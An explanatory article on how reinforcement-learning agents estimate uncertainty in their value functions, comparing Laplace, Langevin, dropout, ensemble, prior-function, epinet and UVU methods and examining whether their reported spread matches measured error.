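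Like the original Gaussian process model, the basic algorithm assumes deterministic transitions. Geist and Pietquin prove that random transitions bias the quantity it minimises, and they remove this bias by adopting the correlated noise of Engel and colleagues. Each update then depends on earlier prediction errors as well as the latest one, so the corrected algorithm can learn only about the policy the agent is following. It also assumes, as Engel and colleagues do, that the remainders of successive returns are independent. Each update takes time proportional to the square of the number of parameters, which is manageable for a few hundred parameters but not for the millions in a modern neural network.

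## How do neural-network agents approximate it?

A critic is the network or other function that estimates an agent's values. In most current agents it is a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Bayes' rule applies to the weights θ in principle:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The integral runs over every possible setting of the weights. It has a closed form if the value is a weighted sum of features and the noise is normal, which is why the Kalman formulas work. A deep network's output isn't linear in its weights, so the integral has no closed form. Numerical integration is also infeasible, since a grid with ten settings per weight would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points for only a thousand weights.

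The likelihood and the prior are also doubtful. Agents usually train a critic by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and a bootstrapped target, which is an observed reward plus the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. *Epistemic Bellman Operators* (van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith) points out that using this loss as a likelihood assumes the differences are normally distributed, which isn't true in general. A designer may know roughly how large the rewards are, but there is rarely a straightforward way to turn such knowledge into a prior over weights, as Vashishtha (2026) notes in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*. Even an exact calculation would therefore give the posterior of a model chosen largely for convenience.

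Most of the approximations that agents use today date from between 2016 and 2021, and newer methods mainly combine them or make them cheaper.

### Approximating the distribution over weights

A Laplace approximation trains one critic as usual and then fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at those weights, so a weight has a small variance if changing it slightly would make the fit much worse. The uncertainty about a value is the variance of the critic's output when the weights are drawn from this distribution. In the earlier example with seven successes in ten tries, the method gives the success rate a standard deviation of 0.145, while the exact figure is 0.131.

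The posterior is harder to approximate for neural networks because many very different settings of the weights can fit the same data, and the approximation covers only the region around one of them. The full covariance matrix for a million weights also has 10¹² entries, so practical versions keep only part of it, such as the diagonal.

A less demanding option is to be Bayesian about only the last layer, which usually computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. If the agent treats those features as fixed, it can use the same exact variance formula as the Kalman method, with P now the covariance of the last layer's weights. With 500 features, P has only 250,000 entries. But the agent then ignores its uncertainty about the features, which is Vashishtha's main objection. If the earlier layers give an unvisited state almost the same features as a familiar one, the two variances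 are almost equal, even if the true values differ greatly.

Langevin sampling adds noise to ordinary training. Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, use the update

w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2η/β) ε

where L is the loss, η is the step size, ε is fresh standard normal noise and β controls how strong the noise is. Without noise, the weights would settle at a minimum of the loss. With it they keep moving, and under suitable conditions they visit each setting with a frequency proportional to exp(−βL(w)). If L is the negative log posterior and β = 1, this is the posterior. The update needs only the gradient of L, so the agent never has to calculate the integral. *Langevin DQN* (2020) applied the idea to a single critic that learns incrementally, and *Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) extended it to continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints.

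Each update takes little more computation than an ordinary training step. But the critic holds only one sample at a time, so estimating a variance requires storing weights from different times or running several critics. Weights from nearby times are similar, so they underestimate the spread. The step size also affects the variance. If a weight's posterior is normal with variance v and the agent uses η = v/2, the samples have a variance of 4v/3 rather than v.

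The noise level may be chosen to aid exploration rather than to match a posterior. Ishfaq and colleagues prove that their method explores efficiently when values are linear in known features. The proof uses noise whose standard deviation grows with the episode length and the square root of the number of features, which makes the estimates optimistic often enough. This choice may suit exploration, but it doesn't make the variance a measure of error. For deep networks, they use a variant based on Adam, a common training algorithm, but the proof doesn't cover this variant.

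### Why dropout need not become more certain

Dropout randomly switches off units of a network during training, and was originally used to prevent overfitting. Since 2016, some researchers have also left it on after training. The agent runs the network several times on the same input and uses the standard deviation of the outputs as its uncertainty. This requires training only one network and running it a few extra times.

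The known objection to dropout is that the spread of its estimates need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises an average loss, which is the same for one copy of the data as for a thousand.

The problem appears even in a critic with a single weight, which dropout removes with probability 0.1. If the critic has to predict rewards whose average is m, the best weight is m, so the output is m with probability 0.9 and zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.3m, whether the critic has seen ten rewards or ten thousand. The uncertainty is also proportional to the value, so it is 30 for an action worth 100 and zero for an action worth zero. Larger networks can learn to reduce the spread, but not in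 response to the amount of data. Osband and colleagues admit that duplicating a dataset is "somewhat contrived". Later versions of dropout adjust the dropout rate to the data, which helps but doesn't guarantee how quickly the approximation improves.

### Ensembles and resampling

An agent can avoid using a distribution over weights by training an ensemble of K critics from different random initial weights. It then uses the standard deviation of their predictions, called the ensemble spread, in place of the posterior standard deviation. Bootstrapped DQN, an agent from 2016, also gave each critic its own random sample of the data, a resampling method known as the statistical bootstrap. In the version that Osband and colleagues tested, each of 20 critics received each transition with a probability of 50%.

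Resampling lets the rewards affect the uncertainty, which the standard Gaussian process method can't do. If each member of a large ensemble predicts the average of its own half of the rewards, the predictions for the earlier record of five 0s and five 10s have a spread of 1.9, close to the usual standard error of 1.7. For nine rewards of 5 and one of 50, the spread is 5.1.

But resampling can only reproduce variation that is already in the data. Suppose an agent has tried an action ten times and failed every time, with each failure recorded as a zero. Every resample then contains only zeros, so all the critics predict zero and the spread is zero. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior on the action's success probability would have a posterior standard deviation of 0.077.

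The problem is worse in unvisited states. If an agent has never received a reward, each critic learns to predict zero in all the states it has seen, and the simplest way for a network to do this may be to output zero everywhere. The critics can then all predict zero in an unexplored region, even though they started with different weights.

### Prior functions

Osband and colleagues solve this by adding a fixed random function p_k, the prior function, to each trainable critic f_k. Member k predicts f_k + p_k, but training changes only f_k. If every reward so far was zero, for example, f_k has to learn −p_k in the visited states so that the sum is zero there. f_k is unlikely to match −p_k everywhere else, so the members still disagree in unvisited states.

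For linear models with normal noise, they prove that a version of this method draws exact samples from the posterior. The simplest case has one unknown value with prior mean 0 and prior variance λ, and n rewards with noise variance σ². For each member, the agent does the following:

1. It draws p from the prior.
2. It adds fresh noise with variance σ² to each observed reward, giving ỹ₁, …, ỹₙ.
3. It chooses the f that minimises Σ(ỹᵢ − p − f)² + (σ²/λ)f².

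The member's prediction is then

p + f = [Σỹᵢ + (σ²/λ)p] / (n + σ²/λ)

Across members, this has variance 1/(n/σ² + 1/λ), which is the posterior variance.

With λ = 100, σ² = 1 and ten rewards, the standard deviation is 0.32, the same as for the Gaussian process. Nearly all of it comes from the noise added in step 2, without which it would be 0.01. Before the first reward, all of it comes from step 1. An agent therefore needs prior functions to represent its uncertainty in states where it has no data, and perturbed or resampled data to represent it elsewhere. With only one of the two, it would be overconfident in some states.

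No such proof exists for deep critics, and Osband and colleagues describe the linear result as a sanity check. The choice of prior function also matters. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the usual choice, a small random network, on a regression problem with gaps between clusters of data. The ensemble's spread collapsed in the gaps, much as it did without prior functions. They found that the random network was close to linear across the whole range, so a few data points probably determine it almost everywhere, and training can cancel it in the gaps too. When they used random sums of cosines instead, the spread grew with distance from the data. The designer sets how quickly it grows by choosing how fast the cosines vary.

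### Getting many members from one network

Training K critics takes about K times the computation and memory of training one, and with few critics, the estimated variance of their predictions is imprecise. With ten critics and normally distributed predictions, this estimate has a relative standard error of 47%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) has the members share most of their weights. Each layer has one common weight matrix, which each member adjusts with its own two vectors. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the matrix has 65,536 entries and each member's vectors have 512 in total, so ten members add only 8% to the layer's size. The spread is still the standard deviation across members. Any sharing risks making the members too similar, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge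 as a weakness of earlier designs that shared whole layers.

An epistemic neural network takes an additional random input z, the epistemic index, so it doesn't need the separate members of an ensemble. Each value of z gives one plausible function, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the output across many draws of z. An ensemble is the special case in which z is the number of a member.

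*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the networks in its title and an efficient version, the epinet. The epinet is a small network that takes the random index z and features from a large conventional network, and adds its output to the large network's prediction. It has a trainable part and a fixed prior function. An agent can run the large network once and the epinet many times, so extra draws take little compute. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of them. This test did not involve bootstrapped targets, which, unlike image labels, depend on the network's own predictions.

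Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use epinets as critics for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They warn that the training loss alone doesn't preserve any spread, because a critic can minimise the loss by ignoring z if the target is the same for every z. Something else has to prevent this, such as a prior function or early stopping.

Vashishtha puts the prior on the data instead of the network's weights. The agent gives the observed transitions random importance, adds invented transitions from a prior distribution, and trains a network on the mixture. The invented transitions play the same role as a prior function because they can contain rewards the agent has never seen. Vashishtha presents this as a single-network method, and one network is enough for an agent that acts on one sampled value function per episode. However, an agent that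 uses the variance as a measure of accuracy needs predictions from several sampled networks.

### Universal value-function uncertainties

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (UVU; Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) obtains an ensemble's variance from the error of one network on an artificial problem. An agent can't measure the error of its value estimates directly because it doesn't know the true values, so UVU creates an artificial problem with the same transitions and policy but with known values.

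The known values come from a network g with random weights that never change. For each transition from state s and action a to state s′, the agent picks the next action a′ with the policy it wants to evaluate and calculates a synthetic reward:

r_g = g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives g(s, a) = r_g + γg(s′, a′), so g satisfies the Bellman equation for these rewards. The agent then trains another network, u, by temporal differences on the synthetic rewards, without training it on g's outputs directly. The uncertainty is half the squared error, ½(u − g)². Both networks take a description of the policy as input, so one pair can cover many policies, which is why the method is called universal.

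If the data show where the policy leads, u can recover g and the error vanishes. Suppose instead that the agent has followed a chain of three states, but the policy being evaluated takes an untried action in the third. If u is stored in a simple table, it keeps its random initial value for that action. If this value is wrong by 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the error is 1.35 one step earlier and 1.22 two steps earlier. The squared error shrinks by γ² per step, as variance does in the uncertainty Bellman equation.

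An ordinary ensemble of tables behaves the same way. Each member keeps its own random initial value for the untried action and passes it back along the chain. UVU's error is the difference between two independent random values, one from u and one from g, so its average square is twice the variance of one member, which explains the factor of one half.

Zanger and colleagues prove the same equality for infinitely wide networks, in four steps:

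1. A very wide network barely changes its internal features during training. A fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, then describes how much a training step on one input changes the output for another.
2. Training by temporal differences therefore has a closed-form result. The final prediction is a linear function of the network's initial predictions and the rewards.
3. The initial predictions of a wide random network follow a normal distribution, so the final ones do too. The rewards shift only the mean, and the covariance depends on the transitions, the architecture and the distribution of initial weights.
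4. The error u − g goes through the same linear transformation as an ensemble member's initial predictions. It starts with twice the variance and so ends with twice the variance.

A single error is a very noisy estimate of this average, so the agent gives u and g several outputs each and averages across them. At infinite width, M outputs give an estimate with the same distribution as the sample variance of M + 1 ensemble members. Even in this ideal case, the estimate therefore has the sampling noise of an ensemble, though it takes less computation.

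The proof assumes a fixed dataset, a fixed policy and infinitely small training steps on all the data at once. It also requires a condition on the kernel that depends on the transitions and can fail. If it fails, temporal difference learning itself may diverge. The experiments used networks 512 units wide, random batches of data and a slowly updated copy of the network to compute the targets, so they test whether the method works outside the theory's assumptions.

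In these experiments, agents had to reach a door of a given colour in a grid world. They learned from a fixed dataset collected by a policy that was good at reaching doors on the south and west walls but chose actions with a random network when the door was on the north or east wall. Before each episode, the agent rejected four of six colours, normally those with the highest uncertainty, and attempted one of the other two. The table gives the average return for three maximum grid sizes. The ensembles used prior functions.

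| How the agent chose what to reject | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Novelty (random network distillation) | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the ensemble of 35. Their 90% intervals overlapped at four of the six sizes tested, and UVU was slightly ahead at the other two. Random network distillation, which trains a network to copy a fixed random one directly, measures only how unfamiliar an input is. This was little help because the dataset contained most combinations of colours and layouts, but the collecting policy had handled some better than others.

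The result is good evidence that UVU can replace a large ensemble for ranking tasks. But rejection depends only on the ranking, so the experiment does not test the scale of the uncertainties.

An ensemble's variance also differs from a posterior variance. In the proof, every ensemble member fits the same data exactly, without resampling or added noise. After one try of an action that ends the episode, all the members predict the observed reward, so their variance is zero. UVU also gives zero, because the synthetic reward is then g(s, a), which has no noise. A Bayesian agent that has seen seven successes in ten tries still has a posterior standard deviation of 0.13. UVU therefore detects where the data don't cover the policy's future, but it doesn't measure how much error random outcomes may have caused in the agent's estimates.

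### What the spread depends on

In all these methods, the estimated uncertainty depends on the agent's design as well as on the data. Architecture and initial weights affect how a critic generalises to unvisited states, and the designer also sets the dropout rate, the Langevin noise or the prior function. An exact posterior also depends on a prior, but the designer chooses that prior to express a belief about environments or values. With a deep critic, the prior over values is usually a by-product of technical choices, and few designers check what it implies.

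The ensemble's spread can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice, the scale of the prior function. Zanger and colleagues considered five scales from 0.1 to 10 for their ensembles and chose 1 by tuning on the largest version of the door task. Across that range, the prior function's contribution to the spread before training varies by a factor of 100. Tuning for return is sensible if the aim is a good policy, but it gives no reason to expect that a spread of 2 means a typical error of 2. Treating the spread as a posterior standard deviation is therefore an assumption that researchers have to test against measured errors.

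## What happens to the variance when values are learned from other value estimates?

In ordinary regression, the training labels are observations. A network that predicts house prices is trained on actual sale prices, and its estimate for one house doesn't change the label of another. A bootstrapped target, by contrast, contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, which may be wrong. Van der Vaart and colleagues therefore argue that the uncertainty about a state's value has to include the uncertainty about the values of the states that follow. Methods built for labelled data don't do this automatically. For example, Zanger and colleagues point out that the standard formula for the variance of an ensemble of very wide networks no longer applies when the targets are bootstrapped.

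Seemingly minor technical choices, such as whether the critics share a target, affect how much of the uncertainty reaches the final estimate. These choices can change the ensemble spread by a factor of ten, even in an environment with a single state.

### A state that returns to itself

Suppose an agent receives a reward at every step and always returns to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's belief about the mean reward μ is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The value satisfies V = μ + 0.9V, so V = 10μ. The agent's belief about the value should therefore have mean 20 and standard deviation 10, or variance 100. The results below are calculated from this equation, not taken from a published experiment.

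Now suppose the agent trains a large ensemble of critics and represents its uncertainty about the reward by giving each critic k a perturbed mean reward μₖ, drawn from its belief about μ. There are several ways to form the targets:

- **Shared target.** Every critic uses the ensemble's average V̄ as the value of the next state, so Vₖ = μₖ + 0.9V̄. The last term is the same for all critics, and the spread is just the standard deviation of μₖ, which is 1.
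- **Own target, fresh noise.** Each critic uses its own previous estimate but draws a new μₖ at every update. The variance v settles where v = 1 + 0.81v, which gives 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, or a standard deviation of 2.3.
- **Own target, lasting perturbation.** Each critic uses its own previous estimate and keeps the same μₖ throughout. It settles at 10μₖ, so the spread is 10.

| Targets | Spread with γ = 0.9 | Spread with γ = 0.99 | Coverage of 90% intervals with γ = 0.9 |
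|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 13% |
| Own, fresh noise | 2.3 | 7.1 | 29% |
| Own, lasting perturbation | 10 | 100 | 90% |

The two schemes with separate targets differ in how the noise adds up. A critic's final estimate is the sum of all its past perturbations, weighted by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. If the perturbation is the same each time, the weights add up to 10. If the perturbations are independent, they partly cancel, and only their squares add up. The agent has one unknown mean reward, so if its estimate is too high by 1, it is too high by 1 at every future step. The lasting perturbation reproduces this. Fresh noise would be correct for an endless chain of different states whose mean rewards are separately unknown. (The uncertainty Bellman equation also gives 5.26 here, because the loop violates its assumption that the agent never revisits a state.)

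Another problem with fresh noise is that the spread depends on the step size. Critics usually move only a small part of the way towards each target, so they average over many draws of the noise. With a step size of a tenth, the spread falls from 2.3 to 0.71. With a lasting perturbation, the spread stays at 10 for any step size that lets training converge.

If the rewards aren't perturbed or resampled, all the critics in this loop converge to the same value even with separate targets, and their spread is zero.

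With a shared target, the missing uncertainty moves into the ensemble's average. With only ten critics, the average of their perturbed rewards has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the shared target multiplies this by ten. If the agent repeated the training with new perturbations, the whole ensemble would typically move by about 3.2, more than three times the spread within it.

### A posterior over Bellman operators

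The Bellman operator B applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any value estimate V, so that B[V](s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. B leaves only the true values unchanged. In *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) argue that agents with bootstrapped targets infer a posterior over this operator rather than over values.

They start from the fact that earlier Bayesian methods treat each target as the true value plus noise. But the agent calculates the target r + γV̂(s′) from its current estimate V̂. Averaged over rewards and next states, the target equals B[V̂](s), which differs from V(s) unless V̂ is already correct. Regression on these targets therefore gives a belief about B[V̂](s), which changes whenever V̂ does.

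Suppose the current estimate in the loop is 20. The targets are then noisy observations of μ + 18, and the agent's belief about this quantity has mean 20 and standard deviation 1. This standard deviation is correct for B[V̂], because V̂ is a known number and only the reward is unknown, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty about the value. If the current estimate were 50, the belief would have mean 47 and the same standard deviation, even though the correct posterior mean for the value is 20.

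A posterior over operators still determines a posterior over values. Each possible μ defines an operator that leaves only the value 10μ unchanged. The agent has to find this value separately for each draw of μ, much as an agent with a model would solve each sampled environment. The ensemble that Fellows and colleagues propose has the right structure for this, because each member has its own perturbation and its own target network, a copy of the critic that follows it slowly until the two agree. However, the method perturbs only the prior, not the rewards, so the members would still agree too closely in a well-visited state, as with prior functions alone.

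Fellows and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the best available approximation of the true operator as the data grow without limit. This also holds for their approximate posterior, which they say has the same limit as the exact one but characterises uncertainty differently. We therefore can't use the theorem to show that the variance is right for a finite dataset, because a posterior that is always ten times too narrow could also satisfy it.

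They also tested the method on driving a car up a hill and swinging up a pole, two control tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for every action. Their agent solved both tasks with all five random seeds, while a variant without separate target networks failed at both. They conclude that agents need to sample from the posterior over operators. But the result may be due more to stable training. The failing variant's uncertainty estimates were unstable, and slowly updated target networks also stabilise agents that don't represent uncertainty. Solving these tasks also doesn't show whether the variance matches the error.

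### Why convergence isn't calibration

In practice, Bayesian agents of this kind alternate between inferring a distribution over values given the current distribution of targets and replacing the targets with the result. In a reply to Fellows and colleagues, van der Vaart and colleagues ask whether this process converges when the dataset is finite. If the result depended on the starting distribution, it would make little sense to call it a posterior given the data.

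To answer this, they define an epistemic Bellman operator, which acts on a whole distribution instead of a single estimate. It draws Q from the current distribution, applies an ordinary Bellman operator B and adds noise ε:

Q_new = B(Q) + ε

They prove that if B is a contraction (it brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor) and ε is independent of Q, the new operator is a contraction on distributions. Repeated updates then converge to the same distribution from any starting point.

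When the policy is fixed, B(Q) = AQ + b, where A contains the discounted transition probabilities and b the expected rewards. If the noise has mean zero, the mean of the final distribution is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation. Its covariance Σ_Q satisfies Σ_Q = AΣ_QAᵀ + Σ_ε, where Σ_ε is the covariance of the noise. Van der Vaart and colleagues write the solution as

Vec(Σ_Q) = (I − A⊗A)⁻¹ Vec(Σ_ε)

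Here Vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one vector, and the Kronecker product A⊗A is the matrix of all products of two entries of A.

For the self-returning state, A = 0.9 and Σ_ε = 1, so the formula gives a variance of 5.26. The agent's variance converges to this value whether it starts at 0 or 400. The result is 19 times too small because of the assumption that the noise is independent of Q. In this state, the noise represents the agent's error about the mean reward, and the value estimate already contains the same error from every earlier update.

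Van der Vaart and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence theorem "does not characterize the optimality of this solution", and explain that optimality depends on the choice of B. The loop shows that the variance can be wrong even if B is the right operator and the mean is correct.

They present Bootstrapped DQN as an approximation of this process, but the theorem may not describe that agent well. Each of the agent's value estimators keeps its own resampled data from one update to the next, so its perturbations are closer to lasting ones than to fresh noise. This breaks the independence assumption but should bring the spread of the estimates closer to the posterior standard deviation.

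A variance that is far too small can still be adequate for choosing between actions. Suppose the state has two actions that both return to it, the policy takes each half the time, and their mean rewards are independently uncertain, each with standard deviation 1. The correct standard deviation of each action's value is 7.1, while fresh noise gives 1.8. But the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of 1.4 either way, because both actions lead to the same future, whose uncertainty cancels out. Van der Vaart and colleagues also found strongly correlated values when they applied their operator to a problem with one state and two actions. The size of the variance matters more when the actions lead to different futures, or when the agent needs to know how accurate a single estimate is.

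If the agent also chooses its actions from the same uncertain values, even the mean can be wrong. This happens in Thompson sampling, where an agent draws one value function from its belief and takes the action with the highest value in that draw. Van der Vaart and colleagues show that the targets are too high on average if a single draw both selects the next action and supplies its value, because the highest of several noisy values tends to have a positive error. For two actions with equal mean rewards and independent fresh noise of standard deviation 1, the higher noise term averages 0.56. In the loop, this adds up to an overestimate of 5.1, while the spread is only 2.0. They suggest using two independent draws, one to select the action and one to evaluate it.

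Real agents also break assumptions that the loop satisfies. *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Vaart, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, describes the convergence result as holding in a simplified setting. Van der Vaart also ran statistical tests of the usual assumption that prediction errors on bootstrapped targets are normally distributed, and the assumption failed on every benchmark tested.

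### Shared targets as a penalty

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, so the agent can't test its estimates by trying actions. It tends to choose actions whose values it overestimates, particularly where data are missing. One remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound, the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its spread. Many agents also use such a bound, or the lowest of the critics' estimates, as the shared training target.

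Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that a shared pessimistic target can make the estimates optimistic. They analyse infinitely wide networks that differ only in their initial weights. Let x be the local deviations of an ensemble member, before they spread through the bootstrapped targets. The spreading multiplies them by

M = I + γC + γ²C² + …

where the matrix C describes how the network generalises from the states and actions in the dataset to the ones that follow them. The penalties that the agent ends up subtracting are

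- with independent targets, √E[(Mx)²]
- with one shared target, M√E[x²]

With independent targets, the agent combines the deviations and then takes the standard deviation, so the penalty can't be negative. With a shared target, it takes the standard deviations first and then combines them. The penalty can then be negative because M can have negative entries, since training a network to predict a higher value for one input may lower its prediction for another.

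In the self-returning state, both methods give a penalty of 10. With the shared target, 9 of this comes from the critics' lower average and 1 from subtracting their spread at the end. The lower bound is therefore correct, although the spread is a tenth of what it should be. In an endless chain of states with separately unknown rewards, the shared penalty is still 10 while the correct standard deviation is 2.3, so the agent is too pessimistic. Weights can also be negative. Suppose one estimate adds −0.75 times an independent deviation (standard deviation 2) to its own deviation (standard deviation 1). Independent targets give a penalty of 1.8, but the shared target gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and subtracting this raises the estimate.

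To check that this can happen outside the infinite-width theory, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear models and γ = 0.5. Each dataset had 25 random transitions, and each state and action had 30 dimensions. They discarded the runs in which learning might diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the intended penalty became a bonus for at least one state and action in the data. The problem can therefore arise without a carefully constructed environment. But the simulations give little evidence of how often it occurs in practice, because the next states were random and didn't depend on the action, and the models had more parameters than data points.

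In 2022, Ghasemipour and colleagues trained each critic on its own targets and used the lower confidence bound of the critics' estimates to improve a single policy. In the hardest tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze using recordings of other routes, with a reward only at the goal. On the two datasets from the largest maze, their agent with 64 critics scored 73 and 71, compared with 40 and 48 for the better of two earlier methods. Versions with shared targets failed completely on the maze tasks with both 4 and 64 critics, although their code differed from the version with separate targets by only two lines. Critics that shared most of their weights were also unreliable on these tasks, although such designs work well in supervised learning.

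On simpler walking and running tasks, a shared minimum over four critics did as well as independent targets. With 64 critics, performance with the shared minimum dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while performance with independent targets stayed stable.

These results support using independent targets to learn good policies, but they don't show that the spread was calibrated. The maze agents subtracted four or eight times the spread, and the multiplier was tuned for each task. If the spread were a correct posterior standard deviation and the errors were normal, the true value would fall more than four standard deviations below the mean only about once in 30,000 cases. Most of the tuned agents also penalized actions outside the data.

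Shared minimum targets remain common. Chenreddy and Delage use an agent with such a target as the baseline for their 2026 offline method, whose critics also learn from a shared pessimistic target.

Training all the critics on the minimum of their estimates also biases the average downward, and the bias grows with the number of critics. In the loop, the lowest of ten critics with a spread of 1 is on average 1.5 below their mean. The shared target includes this error at every step, so the estimates end up about 14 too low, while their spread is still 1.

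Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, measured a bias of this kind in a simulation where an agent decides how long buses should wait at stops. When ten critics shared the minimum of their estimates as a target, the agent underestimated values by 673 on average. When they shared the mean, it overestimated them by 16 and collected more reward. The bias was smaller with the mean for each of the three random seeds. The shared mean removed most of the average error, but it still removes uncertainty about the future from the spread of the critics' estimates, so Zhang and colleagues don't interpret disagreement between their critics as purely epistemic uncertainty.

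### Prior functions in the target

Separate targets create a difficulty of their own when each critic contains a prior function. Diaz-Bone and colleagues write a critic as f + g, where f is trainable and g is the fixed prior function, and rearrange the training loss. The trainable part turns out to learn from the modified reward

r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

The true reward is thus mixed with the difference between two random numbers. In principle, f can learn to cancel this difference wherever there are enough data. But a network trained on limited data has to fit the reward and this noise together, and bootstrapping spreads its errors to other states.

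To fix this, they divide the work among three networks. The first learns the mean value from the real rewards alone. The second learns to cancel g in the visited states, using ordinary regression instead of bootstrapping. The third propagates whatever the second fails to cancel in later states. In the earlier pole-swinging test, this separation improved the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation between uncertainty and error for every prior function they tried. The estimated value of the initial state also stayed closer to the Monte Carlo value. Neither of the two uncertainty scores measures whether the standard deviations are the right size.

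For exploration, Diaz-Bone and colleagues propagate the absolute value of what remains uncancelled, so errors at successive states cannot cancel out. This suits cases like the loop, where the errors all have the same sign, but overstates the uncertainty when they are independent. They chose it because it made exploration more stable and effective. The result is no longer a posterior standard deviation, and they describe it as an optimistic estimate of the novelty an agent can reach.

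### Critics that evaluate different policies

So far, all the critics in the loop have estimated the value of the same policy. They may estimate the values of different policies if each has its own target policy, as in Bootstrapped DQN, where each critic assumes that the agent will take the action that critic rates highest. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* that such critics estimate different quantities, so their predictions aren't samples from a common posterior over what each policy would earn. If the critics share a target policy, their spread represents uncertainty about the value of that policy only.

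Suppose an agent knows that policy A is worth 10 and policy B is worth 20. If half of its critics evaluate A and the other half B, the ensemble spread is 5, although the agent is certain of both values.

The objection applies to separate target policies, not to separate target networks. The offline agent of Ghasemipour and colleagues gives each critic its own target network, but all the critics evaluate the same policy, so they all estimate the same quantity. Separate policies can also be legitimate if the goal is to estimate the value of the best policy, since the best policy may differ between the environments the agent considers possible. But the spread then doesn't measure the accuracy of the value estimate for the policy the agent is following.

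Bai and colleagues propose functional critics, which take a description of the policy as an additional input, like the universal networks of Zanger and colleagues. The agent can then compare all its critics on the same policy. In the earlier example, every critic would predict 10 for A and 20 for B, so the spread would be zero for both.

Bai and colleagues tested an ensemble of ten functional critics on eight tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. Its average return over four random seeds matched or exceeded that of the best competing agent on every task. But the functional critics used more computation, and the experiments didn't separate the effect of the policy input from the effects of the other design choices. Bai and colleagues measured only returns, so it is still unclear whether the spread of functional critics is closer to the actual error than the spread of ordinary critics.

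## Does the reported variance match the measured error?

Zanger and colleagues write that the uncertainty estimates of independently trained critics "correlate well with true estimation errors", and many ensemble methods depend on this correlation. Direct measurements only partly support it, because ensemble spread usually identifies states where data are missing but often ranks errors poorly. Few experiments check whether the size of the spread matches the size of the errors, and the best results on interval coverage come from a slower resampling procedure that most agents simplify.

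### How to measure the error of a value estimate

The researcher first freezes the policy, then trains the critics on it. If the policy kept changing, a critic could be wrong simply because its estimates still reflected an earlier version. To get a reference value, the researcher puts a simulator into a chosen state, runs the policy from there many times, and averages the returns. The critic's error is the difference between its mean prediction and this Monte Carlo value.

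The result applies only to the frozen policy. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) reports that intervals adjusted to have the right coverage under one policy had too little coverage under a very different one.

The reference value is itself uncertain. With 16 rollouts, its standard error is a quarter of the standard deviation of the returns. Suppose the returns have a standard deviation of 4, and a critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, which the critic reports correctly. The reference adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1, so the measured errors have a standard deviation of 1.41. The critic's 90% intervals then seem to contain the true value only 76% of the time. A well-calibrated critic can therefore fail the test unless the researcher runs more rollouts or accounts for the noise in the reference.

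### Regression with gaps in the data

Regression is an easier test, because the training labels don't depend on the network's own predictions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used eight standard datasets, including ones on concrete, wine and yachts. They sorted each dataset by one input, held out the middle third and trained on most of the rest. They repeated this ten times, sorting by a different input each time if the dataset had enough inputs.

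They then calculated two scores. The first, AUROC, measures how well the stated uncertainty separates familiar points from hidden points with large errors, meaning errors above the 90th percentile of errors on familiar points. The second is the correlation between the stated standard deviation and the absolute error, across familiar and hidden points together.

They compared a resampled ensemble of ten networks with the two kinds of prior function described earlier, the small random network and the random sum of cosines. They call the sum of cosines a randomized Fourier network. With m cosines, it is

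g(x) = √(2/m) Σ cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The phases bᵢ are uniform, and the frequencies ωᵢ are normal with standard deviation 1/ℓ. With many cosines (the experiments used 1,024), g behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process in which the values at two points a distance d apart have covariance exp(−d²/2ℓ²). The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two points must be for their values to be nearly unrelated.

| Method | AUROC | Correlation with error |
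|---|---|---|
| Resampled ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Network prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

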